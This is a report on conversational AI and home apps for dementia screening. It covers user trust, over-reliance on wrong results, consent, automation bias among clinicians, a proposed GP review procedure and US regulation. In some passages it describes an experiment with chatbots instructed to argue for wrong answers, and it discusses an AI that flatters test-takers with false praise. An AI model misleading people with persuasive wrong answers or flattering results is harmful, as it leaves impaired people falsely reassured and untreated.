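Hu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening*, interviewed 36 people in China about AI that would give memory tests through conversation. Twenty-four were aged 60 or over and were considered at risk; four of them had a diagnosis of mild impairment and seven had memory complaints. The others were seven family caregivers and five hospital clinicians. The older people and caregivers tried parts of two existing tests, and everyone watched a video comparing a human tester with an AI tester.

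People at risk and caregivers wanted an immediate diagnosis. The clinicians thought the AI should only advise a consultation and never give a diagnosis, because a diagnosis needs several examinations. One 75-year-old woman explained her trust by saying, "Digital things do not lie to anybody." Even if a tool never deceives anyone, its results can be wrong. Others were more cautious, and two wanted a doctor or another professional present during the test.

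Some of the participants' wishes would make the results worse. They asked for encouragement, such as being told they were doing well compared with their peers, and for another try after a careless mistake. An AI that praised everyone would mislead people who were doing badly. One clinician suggested neutral phrases that human testers already use, such as saying that a question is a bit hard. Some participants also wanted weekly or even daily tests, and one hoped that practice would raise her score.

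Interviews like these can reveal what people expect and why, including conflicts that a developer might not have foreseen. They cannot show how common each view is, because the researchers recruited a small urban sample, partly through participants' own contacts. They also cannot show what people would do with a real result. For example, the woman who said that digital things do not lie might still ring her doctor after a normal score.

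### The neotivCare study in Magdeburg

Patients in Magdeburg, Germany, used a real app. In Blotenberg, Boekholt and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptance of Unsupervised App-Based Cognitive Assessment in Outpatient Care*, 19 physicians at 15 practices could prescribe neotivCare, which gives memory tests on the patient's own phone or tablet. Patients could take part if:

- they or a relative had noticed memory problems that had lasted at least six months and seemed to be getting worse;
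- they owned a smartphone and could use it;
- they belonged to one particular health insurer;
- they did not clearly have dementia.

Fifty-four patients took part. The paper does not report how many patients the physicians invited, so the share who declined is unknown. The app set one test a week for 12 weeks and sent up to five reminders if a patient had not started. Thirty-nine patients (72%) completed all 12 weeks.

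Forty-five patients, with an average age of 66, returned a questionnaire. Thirty-four (76%) felt that the app had examined them thoroughly, and seven found the tests quite or very burdensome. Even if none of the nine patients who did not reply felt thoroughly examined, the share would still be 63%. The physicians also returned questionnaires about 45 patients, and considered the app's information dependable or rather dependable for 34.

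This is fairly good evidence of acceptance among patients who own smartphones and have already gone to a doctor. But the questionnaires were anonymous, and Blotenberg and colleagues could not link them to test results, so a patient who felt thoroughly examined may have had a wrong result. Physicians received the report and discussed it with the patient, so the study did not test what people do when they receive a score on their own.

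### How far older people trust AI

On average, older people trust AI less than younger people do. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers and found mostly low acceptance, partly because of concerns about privacy and independence. In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey of social media users, trust averaged 1.76 out of 5 among people aged 65 and over who had used AI for health, and 4.21 among those aged 25 to 34. Older people may also rely on AI advice less. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, an experiment on AI advice that did not involve memory tests, the chance of relying on the advice fell by 0.36 percentage points with each year of age.

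People who use AI tend to trust it more than people who do not. The National Poll on Healthy Aging's *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI* surveyed 2,883 Americans aged 50 and over in February 2025. Seventy per cent of those who had used AI had at least some trust in the information it generates, compared with 34% of those who had not. KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, asked adults of all ages about AI health information and found a wider gap. Sixty-nine per cent of people who had used AI for health trusted it, compared with 18% of those who had not used it for physical health. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to use it. Either way, people who download a home test probably trust it more than the average person of their age does.

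AI users are also more confident that they can spot errors. In the 2025 poll, 57% of users and 41% of non-users thought they could tell when AI information was wrong, but nobody tested whether they could. An earlier poll from the same university, described in MLO's *Most older adults don’t trust AI-generated health information*, asked people whether they could spot health misinformation from any source. Those who rated their memory as fair or poor were more likely to doubt that they could. That caution is reassuring, but people unaware of a memory problem would presumably have rated their memory as good.

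KFF also found that 16% of all adults said they had used AI in the past year to help decide whether to seek medical care. Among those who had used AI for physical health, 58% later saw a doctor or another provider. The rest did not necessarily over-rely on AI, since many may have had questions that did not need a doctor.

Neither poll measured how many people use a general chatbot to check their own memory. People could easily do this by describing recent lapses or asking for a word-list quiz. But a quiz improvised in a chat has no norms for age or education, no tested cut-off and no known false positive rate, so even a capable chatbot would have little basis for telling someone that their score was normal. It could more usefully ask about symptoms, explain their possible causes and suggest an assessment.

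### What people do with wrong advice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying results for home testing. Participants answered questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In most of the experiments, the advisor was a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they did not learn the answers, the chatbot that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

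Like the participants without feedback, people who get a normal score from a home test are not told whether it was right. Ten normal results in a row may increase their trust without providing any new evidence that the test works. The comparison is imperfect because the first two experiments used students, and the chatbots argued their case, whereas a test gives only a score. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation was more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer, so a speech agent that explained its result might lead to more over-reliance than a number on a screen.

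Some people also accept wrong medical advice. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 adults 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Five of the answers were wrong, and between 11% and 36% of participants judged each of these to be accurate. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Only 19 participants were 55 or over, the researchers themselves decided which answers were wrong, and the study did not measure what participants actually did.

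More detailed warnings may not solve the problem. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 500 participants a series of cards about the risks of AI and others a standard one-line disclaimer. The cards lowered trust in AI health information by 0.45 standard deviations but did not make people more confident about when to rely on it. A warning that lowers trust in every result could lead someone to dismiss a correct positive. Advice to see a doctor if relatives are worried, as in the sample negative result earlier, should be more useful, though the experiment did not test such advice.

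Another study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), measured people's choices rather than their attitudes. It asked 1,298 UK adults how they would respond to medical scenarios, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers concluded that people did better with online searches or their own judgement than with a chatbot. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, so the result is weak evidence about the advice people would get today. The method would suit home dementia tests well. Researchers could give people scores that are sometimes wrong, along with details of the tested person's daily life, and see who books an appointment.

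### When the condition affects judgement

None of these experiments set out to recruit people with cognitive impairment, which is a serious gap. To doubt a normal score, a person has to remember recent lapses, recognise them as unusual and weigh them against the result. Dementia can damage each of these abilities. Someone with dementia may also remember that their result was normal but forget the advice that came with it, or forget that the test was two years ago.

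Some people with dementia are unaware of their deficits, a symptom called anosognosia. Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, note that patients can deny having hallucinations while describing clear examples of them. If an app asks such a person whether they have symptoms, they may sincerely give the wrong answer.

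Denial is different, because the person has noticed the problem but does not want to admit it. A 64-year-old man in the Chinese study refused screening although he and his family had noticed his decline. He said he denied it to save face. A 67-year-old woman tore up her results because she distrusted them. The privacy of testing at home might help people like these take a test. It would help less for people who are unaware of any problem, because they have no reason to take one.

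People who are unaware of their symptoms or deny them can trust a screening tool too much or too little. They readily accept a normal score and reject a positive one, whether or not the score is correct. Developers cannot fix this by making the tool seem more trustworthy, because that would also make people more likely to believe a normal score that is wrong. Someone else has to provide the information about symptoms that the person misses or denies.

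### A normal score and a worried daughter

In a hypothetical case, Frank, a 79-year-old retired accountant who lives alone, takes a home test, and the app tells him his score is normal. His daughter, who visits every fortnight, has found unopened bills and a burnt pan. He has also started to repeat stories within a single phone call, but he says the test has settled the matter.

It has not. Suppose that the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85%, as in the earlier examples, and that its errors are unrelated to what his daughter has seen. Frank's chance of being impaired would then fall as follows:

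| Chance of impairment before the test | Chance after a normal score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 9% |
| 60% | 26% |
| 80% | 48% |

If Frank's chance of being impaired is 60% based on his daughter's account, it is still about 26% after a good test score. The app may show 2.5% because it has no information about the bills. The true figure could be higher than 26%, since someone who has worked with numbers all his life may score well despite real decline.

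His daughter could also be wrong. She sees him for a few hours a fortnight, and he may be grieving, drinking, going deaf or just less tidy than she would like. Relatives sometimes have their own reasons for wanting a diagnosis, such as a dispute over money. Her account is still a reason for a clinician to assess Frank, but it doesn't prove that he has dementia. She could offer to go with him to a general check-up, which he may find easier to accept than another argument about his memory. She can also tell his doctor what she has seen, even if the doctor cannot discuss Frank with her.

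The app could have asked at the start whether anyone close to him had noticed a change, and invited him to name someone who could answer a few questions separately. When a normal score conflicts with a relative's account, the app should recommend an assessment and leave the word "normal" out of the headline.

It is important to interview the relative separately from the patient. Breithaupt and colleagues had a voice agent interview 30 patients with suspected dementia, 18 of whom had a relative or other companion with them. Some companions held back or agreed with the patient to avoid upsetting them, then gave the clinician a different account. Patients took nearly three turns for every companion turn in the agent's interviews, compared with about one and a half in the clinicians' interviews. The companions knew that nobody would use the agent's interview for care, which probably made them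 less willing to speak up. The team plans to interview patients and companions separately by phone.

### Who should receive the result

The people interviewed in China disagreed about how to share bad results. One woman wanted her family to hear bad news first so that they could help her. Another wanted her score straight after the test, but preferred not to know if it was bad. A caregiver was reluctant to pass on bad news. One clinician described telling patients with very poor results that they had done okay, then explaining the severity to the family.

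An app should not copy that clinician. It would give a false result to the person who took the test, and a patient who later found out would have good reason to distrust the next result. But the app also should not send every result to a relative by default. The result is Frank's private information, and many positive results are false alarms, which would worry the family too. Some people would avoid the test if they knew their children would see the score.

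The best arrangement is probably for Frank to receive the result himself and decide, before he takes the test, whether his daughter or his doctor also gets it. The app should ask separately about positive results, normal results and missed sessions, because he may want his daughter to know if he stops taking the tests but not to see each score. He should be able to change his mind. If he names nobody, the app can still encourage him to show someone the result.

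### Consent, privacy and passive monitoring

This arrangement depends on Frank understanding what he agrees to. Many people with mild cognitive impairment can decide this, especially if the explanation is short and they can reread it. Someone with more advanced dementia may tap "agree" without understanding, and an app cannot reliably detect this. The people a home tool is designed to find may therefore be those least able to give informed consent. The tool could ask users to say in their own words who will see the result, and direct anyone who cannot to a supported assessment.

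Some people also misunderstand how companies will use their data. AARP, an American organisation for older people, surveyed 1,031 adults aged 50 and over in February 2026. Of these, 69% were uncomfortable sharing health information with an AI health tool. But 34% believed that if a tool calls itself compliant with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, regulations will keep whatever they enter confidential. AARP says this is incorrect, so anyone who trusts a tool for that reason is mistaken, even if its memory test is accurate.

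People also share medical information with AI tools despite worrying about privacy. KFF found that 65% of people who had entered personal medical information into an AI tool were concerned about its privacy. They may have wanted an answer and seen no better way to get one.

In the Chinese study, one woman with mild impairment saw no privacy problem in answering test questions. A younger caregiver objected to an AI collecting information about her or anyone else nearby. One clinician, however, wanted a video of each test to check that nobody had prompted the patient. A developer could make recording optional and tell the clinician when there is no video.

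Passive monitoring makes consent harder to maintain. Someone who takes a test knows when it starts and ends, but a watch or home sensor records continuously and may also record visitors. A person whose memory is failing may forget having agreed to it. If the software reports a change to a relative, the person being monitored could be the last to know that anyone suspected a problem. They might reasonably see this as surveillance and stop wearing the watch, losing any benefit it had.

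Many older people accept devices in the home when they see a benefit. In the 2025 US poll, 96% of those who used AI-powered home security said it helped them live safely and independently. Most had chosen a device with an obvious purpose, but the purpose of software that infers cognitive decline from walking speed or sleep is less obvious. Developers should therefore regularly remind users that monitoring is on, show them what it has recorded, and ask for consent again before using the data for a new purpose. Frank might agree to a sensor that detects falls but refuse to let the same data produce a dementia score.

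## How clinicians review and override automated findings

A common answer to worries about home tests is that the app only advises and a doctor decides. If the app wrongly flags Ruth, her doctor will clear her. If it wrongly clears Frank, his doctor will notice the problem anyway. For this to make the tool's errors harmless, four things have to be true:

1. The result reaches a clinician.
2. The clinician has information that the tool lacked.
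3. The clinician can tell when the tool is wrong.
4. The clinician has the time and authority to act.

One failure is enough to leave an error uncorrected.

### Results that never reach a clinician

When someone takes a dementia screening test at home and scores normal, their doctor will probably never see the result. The person has no reason to book an appointment, and the doctor doesn't know they took a test. Clinician review therefore misses many of the people a home tool wrongly clears, however good their doctors are. Prescription-only rules would help, because a doctor who prescribes a test expects to see the result.

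This worked well in re.cogni.ze, a German evaluation in which doctors recommended neotivCare, the 12-week memory app from the Magdeburg study, to 765 people with memory complaints. Düzel, Griebe and colleagues (2025) report in *Topline results for the feasibility, added value and satisfaction* that 574 people followed the recommendation, and 496 (65% of the original 765) finished the tests and discussed the results with their doctor. Only 40% of patients scored below the app's cut-off for MCI, so many people with normal results also saw a doctor.

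Far fewer people come for an assessment when the health service contacts them first. eRADAR is an algorithm that searches health records for signs of undiagnosed dementia. When staff at two US health systems invited people with high scores to an assessment, only 29% and 31% completed one (Barnes, Karliner and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High‐Risk Patients in Primary Care*). Older, Black, Asian and Spanish-speaking patients were much less likely to come. About half of those who came appeared to have MCI or dementia. If those who didn't come were similar, most of the impaired people the algorithm flagged went unassessed.

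Even a test taken in a clinic may not lead to a conversation. *Effectiveness and utilization of a cognitive screening program for primary geriatric care* checked the records of 312 patients who had taken a computerised test. Doctors had discussed the results with 80% of the patients whom the test classed as having dementia, but with only 45% of those it classed as normal. (Some conversations probably went unrecorded.)

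Scheduling a home test just before a routine appointment avoids much of this. In *A pilot study of at-home online cognitive screening*, older adults tested themselves at home before a wellness visit, then took the MoCA at the clinic. With this schedule, a person with a normal home score still sees a clinician.

### Information the tool lacked

A doctor can ask about medicines, mood, drinking and daily life, and may have known the patient for years. A relative's account is especially informative. *Cognitive tests to help diagnose dementia in symptomatic people in primary care* reviews the IQCODE, a questionnaire in which someone close to the patient describes how they have changed. In the only primary care study, it had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 76% at one cut-off, and 75% and 98% at a stricter one. An app that records only the patient's answers misses the relative's account,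 as does a doctor who never speaks to a relative.

More information does not guarantee a better judgement, though. BioCog was more accurate than primary care physicians who had examined the patients and seen their brain scans. *Optimizing the diagnosis and management of dementia within primary care* cites three studies of how well doctors recognise cognitive impairment in ordinary practice. Across the three studies, the doctors' combined sensitivity was 63% (margin of error 38% to 84%) and their specificity was 87%.

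### Telling when the tool is wrong

Those figures give a rough idea of how a doctor's review would affect a tool's errors, if doctors judge as well as they did in the three studies and their errors are unrelated to the tool's. The estimate uses the earlier example of 1,000 people, 100 of them impaired, and a test with 80% sensitivity and 85% specificity.

| Who goes on to a full assessment | Impaired people found | Impaired people missed | False alarms |
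|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the test flags | 80 | 20 | 135 |
| Flagged people whom the doctor also suspects | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| Anyone whom either the test or the doctor suspects | 93 | 7 | 232 |

When AI screens 1,000 people, a doctor who rejects unconvincing positive results removes most of the false alarms but also dismisses 30 people who are impaired. To catch most of the cases the AI missed, the doctor would have to see all 1,000 people, which would add nearly 100 false alarms.

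Deciding when to override an automated result can be hard. *The use of the integrated cognitive assessment to improve the efficiency* reports on a computerised test given to patients whom GPs had already referred to memory services. Of the 81 patients who received a firm diagnosis from specialists, 63 had MCI or dementia and 18 did not. The test classed 19 of the 81 as healthy, but six of those 19 were impaired. If the GPs had used the test to cancel referrals, 13 people would have avoided an unnecessary clinic visit, but six would have missed one they needed. To get the benefit without the harm, GPs would have to identify those six among the 19, which the study did not ask them to do.

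**Automation bias**, a professional's tendency to accept automated advice despite information that should lead them to reject it, makes automated findings harder to review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes people acting on incorrect advice from automated systems and overlooking problems that a system failed to flag. Ruth's doctor might order a scan because the app flagged her, and Frank's doctor might stop asking about unpaid bills because the app cleared him.

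Physicians trained to check AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and checking its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other group. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

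The evidence from simulated primary care is less clear. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. The doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 75% of cases with an AI assistant and 62% without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time, compared with 39% for doctors who could not, but this difference could be due to chance. Doctors sometimes made the same error without seeing the suggestion because some cases mislead both people and software.

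Autism may be a closer comparison, since clinicians diagnose it largely from behaviour. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians and trainees were right 62.5% of the time when an AI system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% of the time when it did not. Some of that gap may arise because the AI was wrong about the harder cases. Participants tended to feel more confident with the AI switched on, but their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy.

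A tool's good record can make its later mistakes more persuasive. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten images, then wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers. A GP might similarly accept an app's wrong result after a year of seeing its results match the memory clinic's.

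None of these experiments involved dementia, and their error rates do not apply directly to home dementia screening. In the Pakistani and mammogram experiments, the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong, and the Spanish study used deliberately difficult cases. The doctors were also working on test cases, so their mistakes could not harm patients. A radiologist can look at the image again, whereas a GP who receives a home score did not watch the test and cannot repeat it exactly, though the GP can talk to the patient. The Pakistani and Spanish studies both used GPT-4o, which is now old, but that matters less here because the experiments measured how doctors respond to wrong advice, which newer models also sometimes give. These results make it reasonable to expect that some doctors will follow a wrong dementia score, but they do not show how many.

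**Indeterminate results** create a different problem. One might expect a doctor who gets no answer from a tool to proceed as if it did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 US hospital clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with severe breathing problems. An AI system estimated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. On the decisions where its estimates were wrong:

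| What the clinician saw | Treatment decisions correct | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% |
| The AI's wrong estimate | 50% | 41% |
| A message that the AI "defers to you" | 55% | 42% |

Withholding wrong estimates removed the unnecessary treatments they had caused, but clinicians still missed more patients who needed treatment than they did without AI. They seem to have read "no answer" as "probably not", although all of them had confirmed that it did not mean this. The increase in missed patients was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and two among those who had. The effect may be weaker with a memory test that gives only one result, because in this study the estimates still on screen could have distracted clinicians from the missing one. Still, a GP could easily take an indeterminate score as mild reassurance.

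Doctors also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. According to Medical Economics, roughly three-quarters of studies find that people distrust and override algorithms, even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that the tendency is strongest in highly trained experts. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Both findings could reflect the same reluctance to follow software's advice. A GP who ignored every app result would avoid automation bias but would also miss any benefit from the app's correct results.

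### Time, authority and 18 GPs in South Yorkshire

GPs themselves worry about the fourth premise. *Using artificial intelligence (CognoSpeak™) in memory assessments* (Illingworth, Mutlow and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 GPs in South Yorkshire, where a university team is developing the speech agent, now called CognoMemory. None of the GPs had used it. They watched a six-minute video and discussed where it might fit. The GPs were a small group of volunteers, so the interviews can reveal likely problems but not how common each opinion is.

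Many clinicians could see benefits. One felt confident about patients who were clearly well or clearly impaired, and thought the tool would help with borderline cases. Another wanted to use it to monitor people whom memory clinics had discharged with mild cognitive impairment, since a standardised score would show whether they had declined. This might avoid some repeat clinic visits.

They disagreed about where in the process it belonged. Their suggestions included:

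- before the patient sees a GP at all;
- at the practice, between the first appointment and the blood tests;
- at the memory clinic, to sort referrals;
- on open access, for anyone to use;
- nowhere, unless it removed the need to see a GP.

The point at which the test is used affects how much a doctor can correct. If the patient takes it after seeing the GP, the GP already has an opinion to compare with the score. With open access, the GP may not have formed one. If a memory clinic uses the score to sort referrals, a GP who disagrees with it may be unable to overrule it. GPs already complained that clinics rejected patients because they were also depressed or drank heavily, and one wanted nothing else "in the way of me making a referral". English guidance reserves the diagnosis of dementia for specialists, so a GP who is sure that the tool is wrong still needs a specialist to confirm it.

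Almost all the GPs had concerns, and a major one was extra work without funding. The wait for a memory clinic can be as long as two years, and patients and relatives keep returning to the GP in the meantime. A new source of positive results would add to this workload. Negative results could also be a problem for GPs, one of whom asked what should happen to a person who is worried about their memory but scores below the threshold for referral.

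At the time, the developers proposed to recommend referral when the estimated probability of dementia was above 50%. The GPs found this unacceptable, and one said it was "like flipping a coin". That comparison fits patients whose estimates are close to 50%, but many would score well above or below that. As the earlier formula shows, a 50% cut-off is also appropriate only if a missed case is no worse than a false alarm, and few GPs would agree that it is. Illingworth and colleagues say that the team is still working on the cut-off.

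Other studies support the concern about time. In a large Indiana project, clinicians completed a digital memory test in only 11% of eligible appointments (Halsey, 2025, *Older Adults are Open to Cognitive Assessment for Dementia in Primary Care*). Time pressure may also make a bad decision worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts used AI to help estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they changed a correct judgement to match the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it left their estimates further from the truth.

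### What doctors did with automated flags

The best evidence on how doctors respond to flags comes from Boustani and colleagues' trial in nine Indianapolis clinics, which led to the extra tests described earlier. It did not involve a home memory test. Some clinics used only the algorithm that searches health records, while others also let patients answer the ten-item questionnaire through an online portal. If either result was positive, the doctor received a message explaining it and recommending referral to a specialist centre. Doctors received no message about negative results.

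Within a year, 15.4% of patients in the clinics with both tools had a new diagnosis of dementia or MCI, compared with 12.4% under usual care. After adjustment, the odds of a diagnosis were 31% higher (95% confidence interval 5% to 64%).

Judging by the published counts, the questionnaire itself probably did not find the extra cases. Only 476 of the 2,301 patients in the combined clinics completed it, and 65 of them (14%) received a diagnosis. Of the 1,825 who did not complete it, 290 (16%) received one. Doctors had only the algorithm's results for those 1,825 patients, as in the algorithm-only clinics, where the rate was 10%. Boustani and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire made doctors trust the algorithm more, but each approach had only three clinics, so some other difference between the clinics could also explain the higher rate.

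Many flags led to no recorded action. Among patients without a questionnaire, the algorithm flagged 663, and 275 of them (41%) had a work-up within a year, compared with 34% of the patients it cleared. Some doctors surely had good reasons for not investigating, such as a recent normal assessment, while others may never have read the message. The trial did not record their reasons, so nobody can tell sound overrides from ignored alerts.

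The researchers also did not confirm the added diagnoses. They counted diagnosis codes in the health record, which can be wrong. *An Electronic Health Record Algorithm's Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment* checked such codes and prescriptions for dementia drugs against a close reading of 525 patients' records. The reading supported about three-quarters of the cases identified by codes and prescriptions, but this method missed 40% of the patients with impairment. The Indianapolis trial's protocol, *Digital detection of dementia (D3)*, planned to keep the physicians who did the work-ups from knowing which group a patient was in. That would reduce bias, but it would not show whether patients without a diagnosis were well.

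Diagnoses also rose when a clinic's own staff gave the test. Bernstein, Tsoy and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing early detection of cognitive impairment in primary care with the TabCAT-BHA*, followed 21 primary care clinicians with 2,733 eligible patients. Medical assistants gave the tablet test, and the score went into the patient's record. Clinicians who used the test had 1.72 times the odds of diagnosing a cognitive disorder (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.62), and the practice's diagnosis rate stayed higher after the researchers' support ended. The clinicians also reported more confidence and less stress. The study measured diagnoses, referrals and uptake, but not whether the diagnoses were correct.

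The German evidence has the same gap. *Evaluation of feasibility, added value and satisfaction of remote digital self‐assessment* (Düzel, Schoettler and colleagues, 2025) used satisfaction as the main outcome of re.cogni.ze. Specialists rated the app at 5.2 out of 7 and paper tests at 4.4, while GPs had no preference. Half of the patients surveyed felt less worried after using it, but this benefits only those whose results were correct. In the smaller Magdeburg study by Blotenberg and colleagues, doctors felt certain or rather certain that they had made the right decision for 38 of 45 patients. In the autism experiment, such confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy.

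### Refer-MCI: recording the decision twice

To find out whether doctors correct a tool's errors, researchers need to know what each doctor thought before seeing its result. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports pathologists' diagnoses of the same cases with and without AI. Their final diagnoses matched a wrong AI output in 93 of 120 observations, which would suggest severe automation bias if the diagnoses without AI were unknown. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist's diagnosis without AI had already been wrong. The pathologists changed from a right answer to a wrong one in only 12.

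Refer-MCI applies this idea to a home memory test. Düzel, Thyrian and colleagues (2025), in *Refer‐MCI*, describe a plan to enrol about 400 people aged 60 to 80 with memory complaints from 27 specialist practices in Germany. The doctor records a diagnosis and a referral decision, the patient uses neotivCare at home, and the doctor records both again after seeing the result. A memory clinic's diagnosis of MCI due to Alzheimer's disease is the reference standard. When the doctor and the app disagree at first, there are four possible outcomes, and the clinic's diagnosis shows which were right:

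| Doctor's first decision | App result | Final decision | If the clinic finds MCI | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | Normal | Refer | Good override | Bad override |
| Refer | Normal | Do not refer | Harmful change | Helpful change |
| Do not refer | Positive | Do not refer | Bad override | Good override |
| Do not refer | Positive | Refer | Helpful change | Harmful change |

Counting these would show whether a doctor's review improves on the app, and in which direction the review errs. However, the plan is to measure how many *referred* patients have MCI. If patients whom the doctors decide not to refer never visit the memory clinic, nobody will learn whether those decisions were right, and half of the table will stay empty. Writing down a first decision may also make doctors more careful than usual, or less willing to change their minds. The participating doctors are specialists,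 who may judge memory problems better than GPs do.

The team expected the last patient to finish in February 2026. No results appear to have been published by early December.

### A review procedure for a GP practice

The following procedure is for a practice that receives home test results, whether a doctor suggested the test or the patient brought in the score. It borrows from a trial at Kaiser Permanente, a US health system (Nguyen, Langer‐Gould and colleagues, 2025, *Early Learnings from a Stakeholder‐Informed Pragmatic Trial of the TabCAT‐Brain Health Assessment*). In 13 clinics, when a tablet test indicates possible impairment, a nurse asks a relative about daily life, reads the patient's record and suggests a classification before the doctor speaks to the patient. The trial compares these clinics with 13 that do not work this way, but it has not yet shown whether patients benefit.

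1. **Form a view first.** Before opening the report, the clinician notes how likely impairment seems and what they would do without the test. If the patient is a stranger, a nurse takes a short history first. *Basis:* evidence from pathology that a first opinion is necessary to identify changed minds; judgement that writing it down helps doctors to resist wrong advice.

2. **Read a report that shows its limits.** It should give the score and cut-offs, the chance of impairment for someone of this age with these symptoms, and the error rates for the patient's language group. It should also state the device used, any interruptions or help, and what nobody asked about, such as hearing or mood. An indeterminate result should carry the words "this does not make impairment less likely". *Basis:* mostly judgement. A patient group in *Cultural variation in trust and acceptability of artificial intelligence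 diagnostics for dementia* asked for accuracy and possible biases to be stated. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues supports the warning about indeterminate results, but nobody has tested this wording.

3. **See some patients in person whatever the score.** A face-to-face assessment should follow if:
   - the result is positive, or indeterminate twice;
   - the patient could not finish the test;
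   - a relative has noticed a change;
   - the patient has new trouble with money, medicines, cooking or driving;
   - the clinician's first view and the result conflict.

Sudden confusion or rapid decline needs urgent care, not a memory test. This list is based partly on evidence that relatives' accounts are informative and otherwise on judgement.

4. **Override a normal result easily.** One credible reason is enough. If Frank's daughter describes the burnt pan, the GP should assess him and, if still concerned, refer him. The referral letter should explain why the GP disagrees with the score, and the memory clinic should not use that score to reject him. *Basis:* evidence that a test can clear people whom GPs had rightly referred; judgement that missing them is worse than some unnecessary visits.

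5. **Override a positive result slowly.** The clinician should speak to someone who knows the patient, check daily function, and look for another explanation, such as poor hearing or a test in the patient's second language. A different kind of test should follow, and then a date to check again, perhaps in six months. An impression that the patient "seems fine" is not enough. *Basis:* evidence that doctors' unaided impressions miss many impaired people; judgement about the interval and the number of checks.

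6. **Record both decisions.** The note should contain the clinician's first view, the result and software version, the final decision, the reason for any override and, later, the eventual diagnosis. It should list a positive score as a test result and not as a diagnosis. Once a year, the practice can count how many overrides in each direction turned out to be right. *Basis:* evidence that diagnosis codes are often wrong; judgement that a small practice will learn much from its own counts.

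7. **Name someone to follow up people who do not respond.** A nurse or care coordinator, not the doctor, should keep a list of patients who had a positive result or an unfinished test and have not booked an appointment. They should telephone, in the patient's language, and not rely on an online portal, since only 40% of older patients in the Indianapolis health system had an active account. A patient who refuses has the right to do so, as Lozano (2026), in *Closing the gap in recognizing cognitive impairment*, stresses, and the coordinator should record the refusal and tell the GP. *Basis:* evidence that most people flagged by eRADAR did not come, and that even willing patients can wait. In *Performance of Older Adults on the Digital Clock and Recall Test*, 114 patients with abnormal scores waited 65 days on average for a follow-up test, and one waited 224. How many times to call is a matter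 of judgement.

8. **Check people with normal results too.** The coordinator asks them at their next routine visit how they are managing at home, and offers a full assessment to a small random sample. *Basis:* evidence that doctors discuss normal results less often; judgement about the size of the sample. This step can reach Frank only if he has told the practice that he took a test.

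## What regulators require before and after release

A company that sells a home test has legal duties that depend mainly on the test's intended use, meaning the purpose the company gives for it. Regulators judge this from advertisements, app screens and notifications as well as formal labels. Two companies could therefore face different rules for the same memory test if they sell it for different purposes.

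### One app, three claims

Suppose an app asks people to memorise words and match symbols against the clock, then gives them a score. In the United States, the company could describe it in any of these ways:

| The company's claim | What the app becomes | Before sale |
|---|---|---|
| "Exercise your memory and concentration" | Wellness product | No check by the FDA |
| "Gives your doctor a measure of your current cognitive function" | Cognitive assessment aid, on prescription | Usually no FDA review, but the company must meet set requirements |
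| "Detects early Alzheimer's disease" | Diagnostic device | FDA review |

The first claim qualifies as general wellness because FDA's current guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), counts "mental acuity" as a wellness purpose. Its examples are about improving mental acuity, so an app that only measures memory fits less clearly than one that also trains it. The company would lose this status if it named a disease, showed a diagnostic threshold, claimed clinical accuracy or offered screening.

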